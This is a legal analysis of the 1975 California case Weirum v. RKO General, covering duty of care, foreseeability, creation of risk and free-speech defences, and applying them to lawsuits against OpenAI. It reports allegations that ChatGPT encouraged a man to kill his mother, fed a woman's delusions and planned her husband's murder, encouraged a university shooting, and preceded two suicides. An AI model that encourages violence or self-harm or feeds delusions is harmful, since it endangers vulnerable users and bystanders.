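# Weirum v. RKO General (1975) and liability for harm that AI encourages users to do

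## The radio contest, the fatal crash and the verdict

*Weirum v. RKO General* is a 1975 negligence decision of the California Supreme Court. A Los Angeles radio station had offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers chased the disc jockey's car along a freeway, and one of them forced another motorist off the road, killing him. His widow and children sued, a jury found the station liable, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Mosk (1975), in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc*, wrote for a unanimous court that the station owed the motorist a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure him) because its broadcasts had created a foreseeable risk. The court also held that the First Amendment did not excuse physical injury caused by words.

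The case appeals to people who want to sue an AI developer (the company that builds and releases a model or the chatbot based on it) because a stranger died when listeners acted on the station's words, though the station never touched his car. Several lawsuits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now make roughly similar allegations. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (Ayanian, 2026) describes a December 2025 suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged Stein-Erik Solberg to kill his mother and then himself. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a later suit, which alleges that the chatbot fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" for murdering him. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, printed extracts from the complaint of a woman who alleges that a ChatGPT user generated defamatory reports about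 her and sent them to her family and colleagues, and that OpenAI did nothing after she identified him by name.

Ayanian also describes claims by the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, and Zane Shamblin, who was 23. Both died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT. These suits are less similar to the radio case because the users themselves died, whereas the victim in the radio case was a bystander.

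### The contest and the chase

Nobody disputed the facts. The radio station KHJ held 48 percent of the teenage audience in the Los Angeles area, against 13 percent for its nearest rival. To attract a bigger audience and increase its advertising revenue, it launched a month of promotions in July 1970 called "The Super Summer Spectacular". The promotions had a budget of about $40,000 and were meant to make the station "more exciting".

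On 16 July the promotion included a moving treasure hunt. Donald Steele Revert, a disc jockey known on air as "The Real Don Steele", drove a conspicuous red car from place to place. Every so often he told the station where he was and where he was going next, and KHJ broadcast it. The first person to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question or having a particular item of clothing, won cash and a short interview on air. In one announcement, the cash prize was $25.

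Mosk quotes several of the announcements. At 9:30 the announcer said that Steele was heading for the Valley, and that this was a warning so listeners could "get your kids out of the street". Steele had "bread to spread" (money to give away), and listeners should "be on the lookout". At 10:54 the station gave an exact location, an intersection in Canoga Park beside the Loew's Holiday Theater, and offered money to "the first person to arrive" who could name the make of a car that KHJ had helped give away the previous morning. Anyone who knew the answer should "split" (get going). No one in the quoted announcements tells listeners to speed or to follow the red car, but the contest paid whoever got there first.

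Robert Sentner, 17, was in his car in Van Nuys, listening to KHJ and already looking for Steele. Marsha Baime, 19, heard the same information in Northridge. Both drove to the theater in Canoga Park and found that someone else had taken the prize. Without knowing about each other, both decided to follow Steele's car to the next stop and be there when the station announced the next question.

For the next few miles, the two drivers jockeyed for position closest behind Steele, at speeds of up to 80 miles an hour. About a mile and a half before the Westlake offramp, both heard the 11:13 bulletin that Steele was "out on the highway", bound for Thousand Oaks, and "may stop along the way". Steele then left the freeway at Westlake. Either Baime or Sentner (it is unclear from the opinion which) tried to follow and forced another car onto the center divider, where it overturned. Its driver, who was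 alone, died. Baime stopped to report the accident. Sentner paused to tell a passing officer, then continued after Steele, caught up with him and collected a cash prize.

The dead man was a passing motorist, not a contestant or, as far as the opinion records, a listener. Mosk never names him, and the case takes its title from Ronald A. Weirum, the first plaintiff in the caption. The family's complaint was about the contest and the way KHJ broadcast it, and no one contended that Steele's car had exceeded the speed limit at any time. This matters to anyone using the case as a precedent, because an employer is ordinarily liable for an employee's careless driving on the job, and a verdict based on careless driving would have been of no use against a publisher of words. Steele testified that he had noticed cars following him on earlier occasions and had seen the same contestants at consecutive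 stops, though no one had been hurt before.

### Four defendants and one appeal

The widow and children sued for wrongful death, a claim by close relatives for their own loss. The defendants were Sentner, Baime, RKO General as the owner of KHJ, and the manufacturer of the dead man's car. Sentner settled before trial for the full limit of his insurance policy. The jury cleared the manufacturer and returned a verdict of $300,000 against Baime and KHJ. Baime did not appeal, but KHJ appealed from the judgment and from the trial judge's refusal to enter judgment notwithstanding the verdict, which would have set aside the jury's finding for lack of evidence.

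The case passed through California's intermediate Court of Appeal, but that court's opinion helps neither side today. Justia's entry for that decision, *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc*, notes only that the opinion is omitted and that the Supreme Court granted a hearing. The reasoning to cite is in the Supreme Court's opinion of 21 August 1975, in which all seven justices agreed to affirm.

KHJ also challenged a jury instruction, and an AI claimant could easily misuse this part of the case. The family had proposed an instruction that anyone who "undertakes to direct the action of another" must do so with due care. The trial judge approved it but forgot to read it to the jury. No court reporter had been present, so the judge could not confirm the omission until the morning of the third day of deliberations, and then called the jurors back to hear the instruction. KHJ objected that the instruction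 singled out the station among the defendants, and that the jury gave it too much weight because they heard it late and on its own.

The Supreme Court rejected both objections, largely because of what KHJ had done at trial. The station had itself requested an instruction about any business activity that "directs or influences the conduct of others", and a party cannot attack an instruction when it has proposed a similar one. It had also failed to ask for a cautionary instruction when the judge recalled the jury. Mosk expressly declined to examine the merit of KHJ's main complaint about the family's sentence. The case is therefore weak authority for that sentence as a statement of law, although the wording seems to closely fit a suit over a chatbot that coached its user.

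### What a claimant must prove, and to whom

A negligence claimant needs all four of the claim's traditional elements, which Open Casebook's *Duty I*, a chapter of a torts textbook, lists as duty, breach, causation and damages.

| Element | What the claimant must establish | Who decides | In *Weirum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure people in the victim's position | Judge | KHJ owed the motorist ordinary care in running its contest |
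| Breach | The defendant fell short of reasonable care | Jury | KHJ set up a race on public roads |
| Causation | The breach was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm | Jury | The broadcasts stimulated the chase that killed the motorist |
| Damage | The claimant suffered harm | Jury | A wife and children lost a husband and father |

In California, the judge decides whether a defendant owed a duty of care, and can do so before trial. Under the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), jurors have to find only that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. If the judge rules before trial that an AI developer owed no duty, the negligence claim ends without a jury reading the chat logs.

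KHJ appealed after losing before a jury. It argued that it owed no duty and that the record did not show a foreseeable risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in its place would have anticipated. Mosk treated foreseeability as a question of fact, so the court only had to check whether substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, not whether it agreed with that finding. A claimant still trying to get past a motion to dismiss has no verdict for a court to defer to.

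The roles of judge and jury have also become more sharply divided since 1975. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a Supreme Court of California case, a truck driver had stopped to eat a snack beside an interstate, in an area marked for emergency parking only. A pickup driver, who had probably fallen asleep or become ill, left the road, hit the parked trailer and died. The jury put 90 percent of the fault on him and 10 percent on the trucker, which left his widow with $475,298. The Court of Appeal held that the trucker's employer, the Ralphs Grocery Company, had owed the dead man no duty, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

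*Cabral* separates two uses of foreseeability that *Weirum* had combined. To decide duty, the judge asks whether the general category of conduct is likely enough to lead to this kind of harm. To decide breach and causation, the jury considers foreseeability on the particular facts. Whether the truck stood six, 16 or 26 feet from the traffic lane could matter to the jury, but not to whether a duty existed. The judge can still take breach away from the jury if no reasonable juror could find the defendant careless. In a chatbot case, much of the early argument will therefore be about how to describe the category. A court may answer differently for "releasing a chatbot" than for "releasing a chatbot that encourages users who talk of violence."

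The elements also partly overlap. Open Casebook illustrates this with *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a New York case. Railway guards helped a passenger onto a moving train, the passenger dropped a package of fireworks, and the explosion knocked a set of scales onto Mrs. Palsgraf. One can say she lost because the railroad breached no duty to her, or because her injury was too remote a consequence of what the guards did. In California, the choice between such explanations can determine whether the judge or the jury decides the dispute.

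Both labels already appear in the AI suits. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Ayanian, by contrast, expects the negligence claims in the three suits he surveys to depend on causation, and heavily on the facts of each case. If he is right, and judges find a duty, juries will decide most of those claims.

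### Where the ruling binds

California's trial courts and courts of appeal must follow the decisions of the California Supreme Court. The usual authority for this rule is *Auto Equity Sales, Inc. v. Superior Court* (Peters, 1962). Syfert's *Auto Equity Sales, Inc. v. Superior Court*, an online index of later citations, lists Court of Appeal decisions from 2026 that still rely on it. *Weirum* is therefore binding in cases such as the three that Tech Justice Law, a group that litigates against technology companies, announced in October 2026. The group filed them against OpenAI in San Francisco County Superior Court, and one concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

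Even in California, the ruling controls only relevantly similar cases. Mosk wrote that courts must decide duty case by case, and that the standards for one situation "may not be applied mechanically to other cases". A developer's lawyers would therefore need to persuade a San Francisco judge only that a chatbot is different from a radio contest, not that *Weirum* was wrong.

The Solberg suit is in federal court in Northern California. A federal judge hearing a negligence claim under California law must follow the California Supreme Court's view of that law, including *Weirum*'s ruling on duty. The First Amendment is federal law, on which the US Supreme Court has the last word, so a federal judge is free to disagree with what *Weirum* says about it.

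*Weirum* is only persuasive authority where another state's law applies. The Florida State University suit is before a federal court in Florida, and if Florida negligence law governs it, the judge may adopt *Weirum*'s reasoning or ignore it. Filing in San Francisco does not guarantee that California law will apply, because a California court may conclude that an injury in another state is governed by that state's law.

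Courts can rely on decisions that do not bind them, as Mosk did in *Weirum* when he drew support from *Shafer v. Keeley Ice Cream*, a 1925 Utah case. Employees on a company's parade float had thrown candy into the crowd, and children running to collect it injured a spectator. The Utah court held that the company had induced the children's response by throwing the candy. KHJ argued that the case was different because the ice cream company had actually known that children were following the float and scrambling for candy. The California court rejected this argument. It said that actual knowledge had merely spared the Utah court from deciding whether the children's behavior was foreseeable, and that in *Weirum* the jury had decided foreseeability on the evidence.

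## Establishing a duty of care: foreseeable risk and other people's conduct

KHJ mainly argued on appeal that it owed the dead motorist no duty of care, because two teenagers it did not control had caused the crash. Mosk started from the general rule that everyone must use ordinary care to prevent their conduct from injuring others. He then asked whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the teenagers' own negligence excused the station, whether the risk was unreasonable, and whether the station had created the risk or merely failed to prevent it. Someone suing over harm that an AI encouraged must address the same four questions, although later cases have changed who decides some of them.

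### Foreseeable harm without an earlier accident

Most of the evidence of foreseeability was common knowledge about teenagers. It was midsummer, school was out, and young people were looking for relief from boredom. KHJ offered money and a moment of fame to whoever responded fastest. The jury could infer that listeners who missed the prize at one stop would race to the next and disregard highway safety. Steele's testimony that cars had followed him before was direct evidence that something like this was already happening.

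KHJ said that Steele's knowledge was irrelevant because no one had been hurt. Mosk answered that this "confuses foreseeability with hindsight". If the law required an earlier injury, the first victim of any new danger could never recover. This helps AI claimants, since a developer can often say that no user had done quite the same thing before. But it only removes that objection, and the claimant still needs some equivalent of Steele's testimony, such as the developer's own test results or earlier complaints from users.

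The defendant does not have to foresee exactly how the harm will happen. Bird (1983), in *Bigbee v. Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co.*, applied *Weirum* to the case of Charles Bigbee, who was injured in a telephone booth after midnight. The booth was in a liquor store's parking lot, 15 feet from a six-lane road. An allegedly drunk driver veered toward it. Bigbee saw the car coming and tried to get out, but the door allegedly jammed. The trial judge ruled for the telephone companies without a trial, and the California Supreme Court reversed.

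The companies needed to foresee only the general character of the harm, that a car might hit someone in the booth. The harm needed only to be "likely enough in the setting of modern life" for a thoughtful person to take it into account, even if it was not probable. Unlike the Weirum family, Bigbee also had evidence of an earlier accident, in which another car had hit a booth at the same spot 20 months before.

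### When someone else's act is the hazard

KHJ relied on a maxim that people may assume others will not act negligently. Mosk accepted this only where there was no reason to expect the other person's conduct. If a defendant's conduct is careless because it is likely to provoke a certain reaction, that reaction cannot also excuse the defendant. The reckless driving that the broadcasts prompted was the danger to the motorist, so it did not break the chain of causation between KHJ's conduct and his death.

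The court took this rule partly from *Richardson v. Ham*, a 1955 California case. *The Death of Palsgraf* (Buck, 1979) recounts that passers-by found a construction company's bulldozer unlocked and took it for a joyride. The company owed a duty to the people the joyride harmed.

*Weirum*'s version of the rule covers reactions "whether innocent or negligent", and the teenagers were at worst reckless. Several of the suits against OpenAI concern deliberate killings, which that wording does not cover. In *Bigbee*, Bird quoted a wider version from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which also covers acts that are "intentionally tortious, or criminal". A murder victim's family therefore needs *Bigbee* as well as *Weirum* on this point, although *Bigbee* concerned a drunk driver and not a planned attack.

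The rule also applies only after the claimant has shown why the defendant's conduct was careless. That was easy in Weirum, because the contest rewarded the behavior that killed the motorist. If a chatbot's advice about medication happens to help a poisoner, a claimant would have more trouble showing that the risk of poisoning made the advice careless.

### Weighing the risk against a safer alternative

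Almost every activity carries some danger, so Mosk required the gravity and likelihood of the harm to outweigh the usefulness of the conduct. He concluded that neither entertainment nor advertising revenue could justify the risk of death from a high-speed chase. KHJ could have entertained listeners and earned that revenue with a contest that did not endanger motorists.

In Weirum, Justice Mosk compared the contest with a safer contest, so he did not need to ask how valuable radio was as a whole. A plaintiff suing an AI developer should want the same kind of comparison, since it would be very hard to persuade a court that a widely used chatbot has little value. The plaintiff would do better to identify a particular safeguard and show that the developer could have added it without making the product much less useful.

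The partial dissent in *Bigbee* shows how much this choice can matter. Justice Kroninger quoted *Weirum*'s test and concluded that the companies owed no duty over the location of the booth. He reasoned that public telephones near roads were useful, and he saw no suggestion that the companies could have done anything differently except not have one there. But he agreed that a jury should hear the claim about the jammed door, because a sticky door needlessly added to the danger. His reasoning would favor an AI developer sued for releasing a chatbot at all, but it would favor the claimant if the complaint is about a defect that the developer could have fixed.

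### Creating a risk or failing to prevent one

KHJ also cited section 315 of the Restatement, under which no one has a duty to control a third party's conduct without a recognized special relationship, such as the one between a school and its pupils. Mosk held that this rule applies only to nonfeasance, the failure to help someone or protect them from a risk. The ordinary duty of care covers misfeasance, which means making someone's position worse by creating a risk. KHJ had relied on a case in which a school district owed no duty to children injured on their way to and from school. The court considered that case irrelevant because the motorist's family was not complaining that KHJ had failed to step in.

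*Shafer v. Keeley Ice Cream*, the Utah case about candy thrown from a parade float, was a better match. The Utah court had distinguished earlier cases in which the defendant had done nothing to set the harmful conduct in motion.

KHJ's broadcasts started the chase, so the station could owe a duty of care without a special relationship to the two teenagers or the motorist. This is probably the most valuable part of the decision for someone suing over a death caused by a chatbot's user. If the developer created the risk, the victim's family does not have to show that the developer had a relationship with the victim or control over the user.

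### The warning about stores and ticket sellers

KHJ predicted "an avalanche of obligations" for businesses. It argued that an athletic department would owe a duty to a fan injured while hurrying to buy one of a limited number of tickets, and that a department store would be liable for injuries during a "while-they-last" sale.

Mosk replied that the contest was a "competitive scramble", unlike an ordinary invitation to get something in short supply, and that live broadcasts during the pursuit intensified the thrill of being the only winner. At a sale, people hurry because the goods are scarce, and the seller cannot avoid that hurry. But KHJ had tried to generate a race on public streets and had accelerated it with "repeated importuning by radio".

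This is a fair answer to KHJ's two examples, but it is hard to turn into a rule. The court mentioned several features (a single winner, public streets, live and repeated urging, a defendant that wanted a race) without saying which were essential. The point about scarcity is also weaker than it looks, because a store that advertises ten televisions at a tenth of their normal price has created the scarcity itself, usually to draw a crowd. If shoppers trample someone at the door, the remaining differences from KHJ's contest are that the shoppers were not racing on a public road and the store did not keep urging them on as they ran.

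The most workable reading of *Weirum* is probably that a defendant must have promoted the dangerous behavior itself, not just something people might pursue dangerously. The station's contest rewarded speed, whereas a ticket office gets its money whether or not the buyers run. On this reading, the live bulletins are strong evidence of promotion, but a claimant could still win without similar evidence. A developer will prefer to confine *Weirum* to live urging toward a physical race, and the opinion does not rule out that narrower reading.

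*Melton v. Boustred* (2010), a decision of California's intermediate Court of Appeal, fits the first reading. A man advertised a party at his house with an unrestricted invitation on MySpace, a social network. FindLaw's *No Duty of Care Owed By MySpace Party Host* (2010) reports that a group of unknown people beat and stabbed the claimants. The claimants argued that the host had a duty not to actively create a dangerous, out-of-control party, and that the invitation counted as active conduct. According to Overlawyered's *Open MySpace invitation to house party did not make assault “reasonably foreseeable”* (2010), they said a public invitation to a free party with music and alcohol was "substantially certain" to lead to an injury.

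The court found neither misfeasance nor a special relationship. The claim failed on the pleadings, according to the law firm GJEL's guide *The Legal Liability of a Social Host in California*, so no jury considered whether the violence was foreseeable. The host's conduct differs fairly clearly from KHJ's, because the host invited people to a party and the invitation did not reward or encourage an attack.

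A claimant who alleges only that an AI developer opened its chatbot to everyone, including some dangerous people, is in much the same position as the party guests. A claimant whose chat logs show the chatbot urging the user to attack has a much stronger argument that *Weirum* applies, provided the court treats the chatbot's replies as the developer's own conduct.

### Whether judge or jury controls duty

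Buck argued in the *San Diego Law Review* that *Weirum* in effect let the jury decide whether a duty existed. Previously, the judge considered foreseeability when deciding whether there was a duty, and the jury considered it again when deciding whether the defendant was careless. In *Weirum*, duty depended mainly on foreseeability, which the court left to the jury, so one finding settled both questions.

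Later cases gave him some support. In *Sparks v. City of Compton* (1976), undercover police had started a car chase in which the fleeing suspects injured another motorist. The Court of Appeal said that the jury decides foreseeability and that foreseeability determines duty. In *Ewing v. Cloverleaf Bowl* (1978), a bar had served a young man ten shots of 151-proof rum in under an hour and a half, and he died of alcohol poisoning. The Supreme Court took the bartender's duty for granted and left the remaining issues to the jury.

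Buck mostly welcomed the change, which he thought would help injured people recover damages, though people sometimes cite this article as a criticism of *Weirum*. He also believed judges should keep one check on liability, public policy. In one of his examples, a pupil sued a San Francisco school district for failing to educate him adequately. The court dismissed the claim because it feared countless similar suits and an incalculable burden on schools.

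If Buck's account were still accurate, an AI claimant could usually reach a jury by alleging that the harm was foreseeable. *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery*, the 2011 case about the parked truck, made this much harder by requiring the judge to assess foreseeability for a whole category of conduct. The Supreme Court of California noted that a passage it borrowed from *Bigbee*, about cars that leave the road, had concerned "an issue of breach, not duty". By the same logic, much of the evidence in *Weirum*, such as the school vacation and the cars that followed Steele, would now mainly help prove breach.

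The 2011 decision also helps claimants, because it treats a duty of care as the default. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Courts should create an exception only where public policy clearly supports one, and only for an entire category of cases. They use a list of factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968):

- how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the claimant suffered injury, and how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it;
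- how morally blameworthy the conduct was, and whether liability would help to prevent future harm;
- how heavily a duty would burden the defendant and the community, and whether insurance is available.

Mosk did not work through this list in 1975. KHJ had asked him to apply a different set of factors, from a case about a lender that financed defective houses, and he refused because they were designed for a contractual setting. A claimant in an AI case will therefore find little in *Weirum* on factors such as insurance or the wider social consequences of liability, and will need other sources for that part of the argument.

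The closeness of the connection will probably be the hardest factor. In *Cabral*, the Supreme Court of California discussed two earlier cases in which the connection was too remote. In one, a woman left her key in her unlocked car, and a thief stole the car and injured someone by driving carelessly. In the other, police arrested a drunk driver beside a freeway, and a passing vehicle killed the tow-truck driver who came to remove her car. Neither woman owed a duty to prevent the harm that followed.

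The court distinguished both cases partly because no third party's negligence had intervened between the trucker's decision to park and the pickup driver's death. A claimant suing over an AI's encouragement cannot make this argument when a user has killed someone. They will need to combine *Cabral*'s presumption of a duty with *Weirum*'s rule that an anticipated reaction can be the hazard that makes the defendant careless.

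Claimants outside California may face a different test. California judges still treat foreseeability as a major factor in deciding whether a duty exists. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, which succeeded the version KHJ cited, would remove foreseeability from that decision and generally have the jury consider it instead.

### Creating a risk after *Brown*

Kruger (2021) gave the latest major restatement of these rules in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*. Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued USA Taekwondo, which governs the sport, and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. The Court of Appeal let the claim against USA Taekwondo proceed but dismissed the claim against the Olympic Committee, which had no special relationship with the coach or the athletes. The Supreme Court approved the Court of Appeal's method without reviewing how it had been applied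 to either organization.

Kruger cited *Weirum* for the principle that the general duty of care applies when the defendant has "created a risk", including by making the claimant's position worse. A claimant who cannot show this must establish a special relationship or some other recognized source of a duty to protect. The judge considers the *Rowland* factors, which can limit a duty but not create one, only after the claimant has established a duty in one of these ways. A claimant therefore cannot make up for a weak argument that the developer created the risk by arguing that the harm was foreseeable and that the developer could easily afford insurance.

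The court also criticized *Weirum*'s terms "misfeasance" and "nonfeasance" as "imprecise and prone to misinterpretation", and said that the proper question is "whether the actor's entire conduct created a risk of harm". Wohlfeil (2023), in *Tentative Ruling*, still used *Melton*'s distinction between misfeasance and nonfeasance when allowing a negligence claim to go ahead.

The new wording should help AI claimants. Many of their allegations sound like omissions, such as not ending the conversation or not testing the model properly before release, and a developer could describe each of these as nonfeasance. A judge who looks at the developer's entire conduct may instead see the release of a product without adequate safeguards. Kruger took a similar view of an older case in which a company left a truck unsecured in a high-crime area, where someone stole it and caused an injury. Kruger treated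 the case as being about the company's own risky conduct, although the company had failed to secure the truck.

Mere involvement in the events is not enough, however. Kruger noted that a defendant may be more involved than a chance spectator and still play "no meaningful part in exposing the plaintiff to harm". If a user who already had a settled plan to kill someone mentioned it to a chatbot and received a bland reply, it would be difficult to show that the developer had increased the risk to the victim. Chat logs in which the user becomes more determined or better prepared during the conversation would be much stronger evidence of increased risk.

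A claimant who cannot show that the developer increased the risk can still try to prove a special relationship. *Brown* recognizes relationships that give the victim a right to expect the defendant's protection and relationships that give the defendant an ability to control the dangerous person. *Tentative Ruling* (Schwarm, 2022) quotes *Melton* as saying that such relationships generally involve "some kind of dependency or reliance". This emphasis on dependency might help the family of a user who came to depend on a chatbot and then died by suicide, but it offers little to the family of a bystander who never used the product.

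The bystander's family would have to argue that the developer could control the user. In *Brown*, the Court of Appeal found that USA Taekwondo could control the coach because it had registered him, disciplined him and eventually banned him. The ban barred him from the competitions where he had access to young athletes. A developer can suspend a user's account, but that does not stop the user from attacking someone.

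Even if a judge accepted that the developer had enough control, the *Rowland* factors could still defeat the claim. Kruger gave the example of *Castaneda v. Olsher*, in which a mobile home park tenant, a bystander, was injured in a gang-related shooting. The landlord had a special relationship with the tenant but no duty to refuse homes to people he believed were gang members. Such a duty would have encouraged discrimination by race, dress or reputation, and probably would not have prevented many shootings. A developer could make a similar argument against a duty to turn away users who seem dangerous, though it would be less persuasive against a duty to stop the chatbot from encouraging them.

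## Answering the free-speech defence

A developer that owes a duty of care can still argue that the First Amendment protects whatever its chatbot wrote. KHJ made much the same argument about its contest, and Mosk rejected it in three sentences as "clearly without merit". He wrote that the issue was civil accountability for the foreseeable results of a broadcast that had created an undue risk, and that the First Amendment does not permit physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

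This approach is generous to claimants, because the family had to prove that KHJ was negligent but not that it wanted anyone to drive dangerously. However, Mosk cited no First Amendment cases and offered no test for when words lose their protection. The fact that the liability was civil does little to answer the free-speech defence, because the US Supreme Court had already held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that the First Amendment limits civil damages as well as criminal penalties.

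Taken literally, Mosk's last sentence would make a novelist or a film studio liable for any injury that their work foreseeably inspired. California's Court of Appeal declined to impose such broad liability in three cases over the next 13 years.

### A television film, a cinema shooting and a song

In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), the claimant was nine when other minors assaulted her on a San Francisco beach. She alleged that they had copied a scene from *Born Innocent*, a film that NBC had broadcast a few days earlier. Her lawyers conceded that NBC had not set out to encourage violence, but argued that showing the scene was negligent. The court held that negligence was not enough to make NBC liable, because broadcasters who had to pay for every imitation would censor themselves.

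*Bill v. Superior Court* (1982) arose from a shooting outside a cinema that was showing *Boulevard Nights*, a film about street gangs. The injured claimant argued that the filmmakers should have known the film would attract violent, armed people and should have warned the public. She said she was not complaining about the film's content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl summarized the case in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), a ruling on addictive apps.

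In *Bill*, the Court of Appeal accepted that liability would have "a chilling effect" on the choice of subjects for films. But it declined to decide the case on First Amendment grounds alone, because a state might sometimes be able to require a warning about people's foreseeable reactions to protected speech. It held instead that the filmmakers had no duty to warn. No one had accused them of any other conduct that increased the risk of violence near the cinema "in order to obtain some commercial rewards". KHJ's conduct on the roads fairly fits that description. A developer that cites *Bill* as a First Amendment victory therefore overstates the decision.

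*McCollum v. CBS* (1988) is a much better case for developers. John McCollum, 19, died by suicide after listening to records by Ozzy Osbourne, whose songs included "Suicide Solution". His parents sued Osbourne and his record company, alleging that the lyrics had incited their son to kill himself. The court held that the First Amendment barred the claim. According to Kuhl, the court also found that the parents had not established the elements of negligence, in particular that the harm was foreseeable.

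### Why KHJ's words were different

The *McCollum* court applied the incitement test from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Under that test, the First Amendment does not protect speech that is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Suicide is not a crime in California, so the court adapted the test to require the parents to show that the music was "directed and intended" to bring about listeners' imminent suicide and was likely to do so.

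KHJ would probably have won under this test. Its bulletins were likely to cause dangerous driving almost immediately, but the station wanted listeners to arrive first and did not intend them to break the law. So either *Weirum* conflicts with *McCollum*, or some speech can lead to liability without being incitement.

The *McCollum* court took the second view. It pointed out that Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and was not interacting with particular listeners or urging them to act in real time. The *Olivia N.* court had also treated *Weirum* as a case about a broadcaster that urged its audience to do something dangerous.

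This distinction is sensible because stopping KHJ's contest would not have kept any idea from the public. NBC and CBS had released a drama and a song to the general public, and holding them liable would have given other companies a reason to avoid violence and suicide as subjects. KHJ urged a specific act, and did so live, when it could still have changed course. That matters more than its commercial motive, which cannot by itself explain the different results because NBC and CBS were also businesses.

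Kuhl supported Mosk's sentence with another principle, from *Aguilar v. Avis Rent A Car* (1999), that a law aimed at conduct can apply to someone who breaks it with words. For example, telling an enemy the nation's defense secrets is treason. Words are therefore not automatically immune, but the principle does not explain why KHJ lost and CBS won, because the law of negligence was equally general in both cases.

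Speech other than incitement can also lead to liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. The ruling could matter if a chatbot drew up a plan for a killing, although a developer is unlikely to concede that it intended to help.

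### The mushroom guide

Some plaintiffs sue over inaccurate information rather than encouragement. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher for product liability and negligence, among other things. The federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled against them.

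On the product liability claim, the court in *Winter* held that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and added that software that fails to produce its intended result might be similar to the charts. AI claimants often quote this remark, but Kuhl pointed out that *Winter* did not involve software, so the remark is not binding. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes.

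The second ruling, *Winter*, helps an AI developer less than it first appears to. Putnam had published someone else's book, but an AI developer trains and tests the system that composes a chatbot's answers. *Winter* also lists negligence among the doctrines that can apply to ideas and expression. The ruling is still a serious obstacle for someone who relied on a chatbot's bad advice, and *Weirum* helps them little because KHJ gave its listeners accurate information.

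### The 2023 social media ruling

*Weirum* came up again when minors and their parents sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They alleged that features such as endless scrolling and round-the-clock notifications had addicted children, leading to depression, eating disorders and self-harm. The companies argued that the claims would fail even if every allegation were true. In October 2023, Judge Kuhl let two claims proceed, one for negligence and one alleging that Meta had fraudulently concealed the dangers, and dismissed the rest.

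Kuhl cited *Weirum* several times, spelling it "Weirun", for the principle that a wrongful act can lead to liability even though it involves speech. She also used it to reject the companies' argument that California courts do not impose duties on people who distribute expressive content. But she wrote that KHJ was liable to "a listener that was killed" while pursuing the prize, when the victim was a passing motorist. The mistake does not undermine her conclusion, but it obscures the fact most useful to a bystander, that the station was liable for the death of someone who was not pursuing the prize, so a bystander's lawyer should cite Mosk's opinion directly.

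Kuhl preferred negligence to product liability, which holds sellers liable for defective products, in some forms without proof of carelessness. She compared using product liability here to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". The platforms were not tangible, and their algorithms gave each user a different experience, so it was hard to say what an ordinary consumer expected of them. A grandmother might want pictures of her grandchildren, while a business might want customers. The complaint was really about how the companies had behaved.

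All of this applies at least as well to a chatbot, which writes a new answer for every user. A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, who may disagree. But a claimant in California has good reason to plead negligence as well as product liability, if only because *Weirum* is a negligence case.

Kuhl found a duty under section 1714, California's default rule, so she did not need to decide whether the companies had a special relationship with their young users. The claimants alleged that the companies intended children to use the platforms heavily and knew from their own research that this could harm them. The companies did not argue that they were free of moral blame or that liability would fail to prevent future harm.

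She also stressed that the children were "not mere bystanders", so the ruling is less helpful to someone attacked by a chatbot's user. On causation, she mentioned *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), in which a driver using Apple's video-calling app crashed into the claimants' car. The Court of Appeal held that no reasonable person could find Apple responsible. A bystander suing an AI developer would need to explain why their case is closer to *Weirum* than to *Modisette*, most obviously by arguing that Apple had not encouraged anyone to make video calls while driving.

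Kuhl rejected the companies' First Amendment defense because she separated the design of the platforms from their content. Using a comparison from *Winter*, she likened the design features to the physical material of a book of Shakespeare's sonnets rather than to the sonnets themselves. The features allegedly harmed children whatever they were watching, so liability would not penalize any particular message.

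Kuhl accepted that a claim about harmful content would be different. She cited *Estate of B.H. v. Netflix* (2022), in which a federal court dismissed a claim that Netflix had recommended a series about suicide to vulnerable children. But she also drew on cases that let people avoid unwanted speech, such as *Rowan v. U.S. Post Office Department* (1970), which upheld a householder's right to stop sexually provocative mail. If the children were addicted, they could not control what the platforms sent them.

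Only part of this reasoning applies to a chatbot that encourages violence. The claimant can challenge design choices, such as training a model to agree with its users or to prolong conversations. But the encouragement itself consists of words. If those words caused the harm, Kuhl's distinction may help the developer, and the claimant has to rely on Mosk's sentence about words and acts.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

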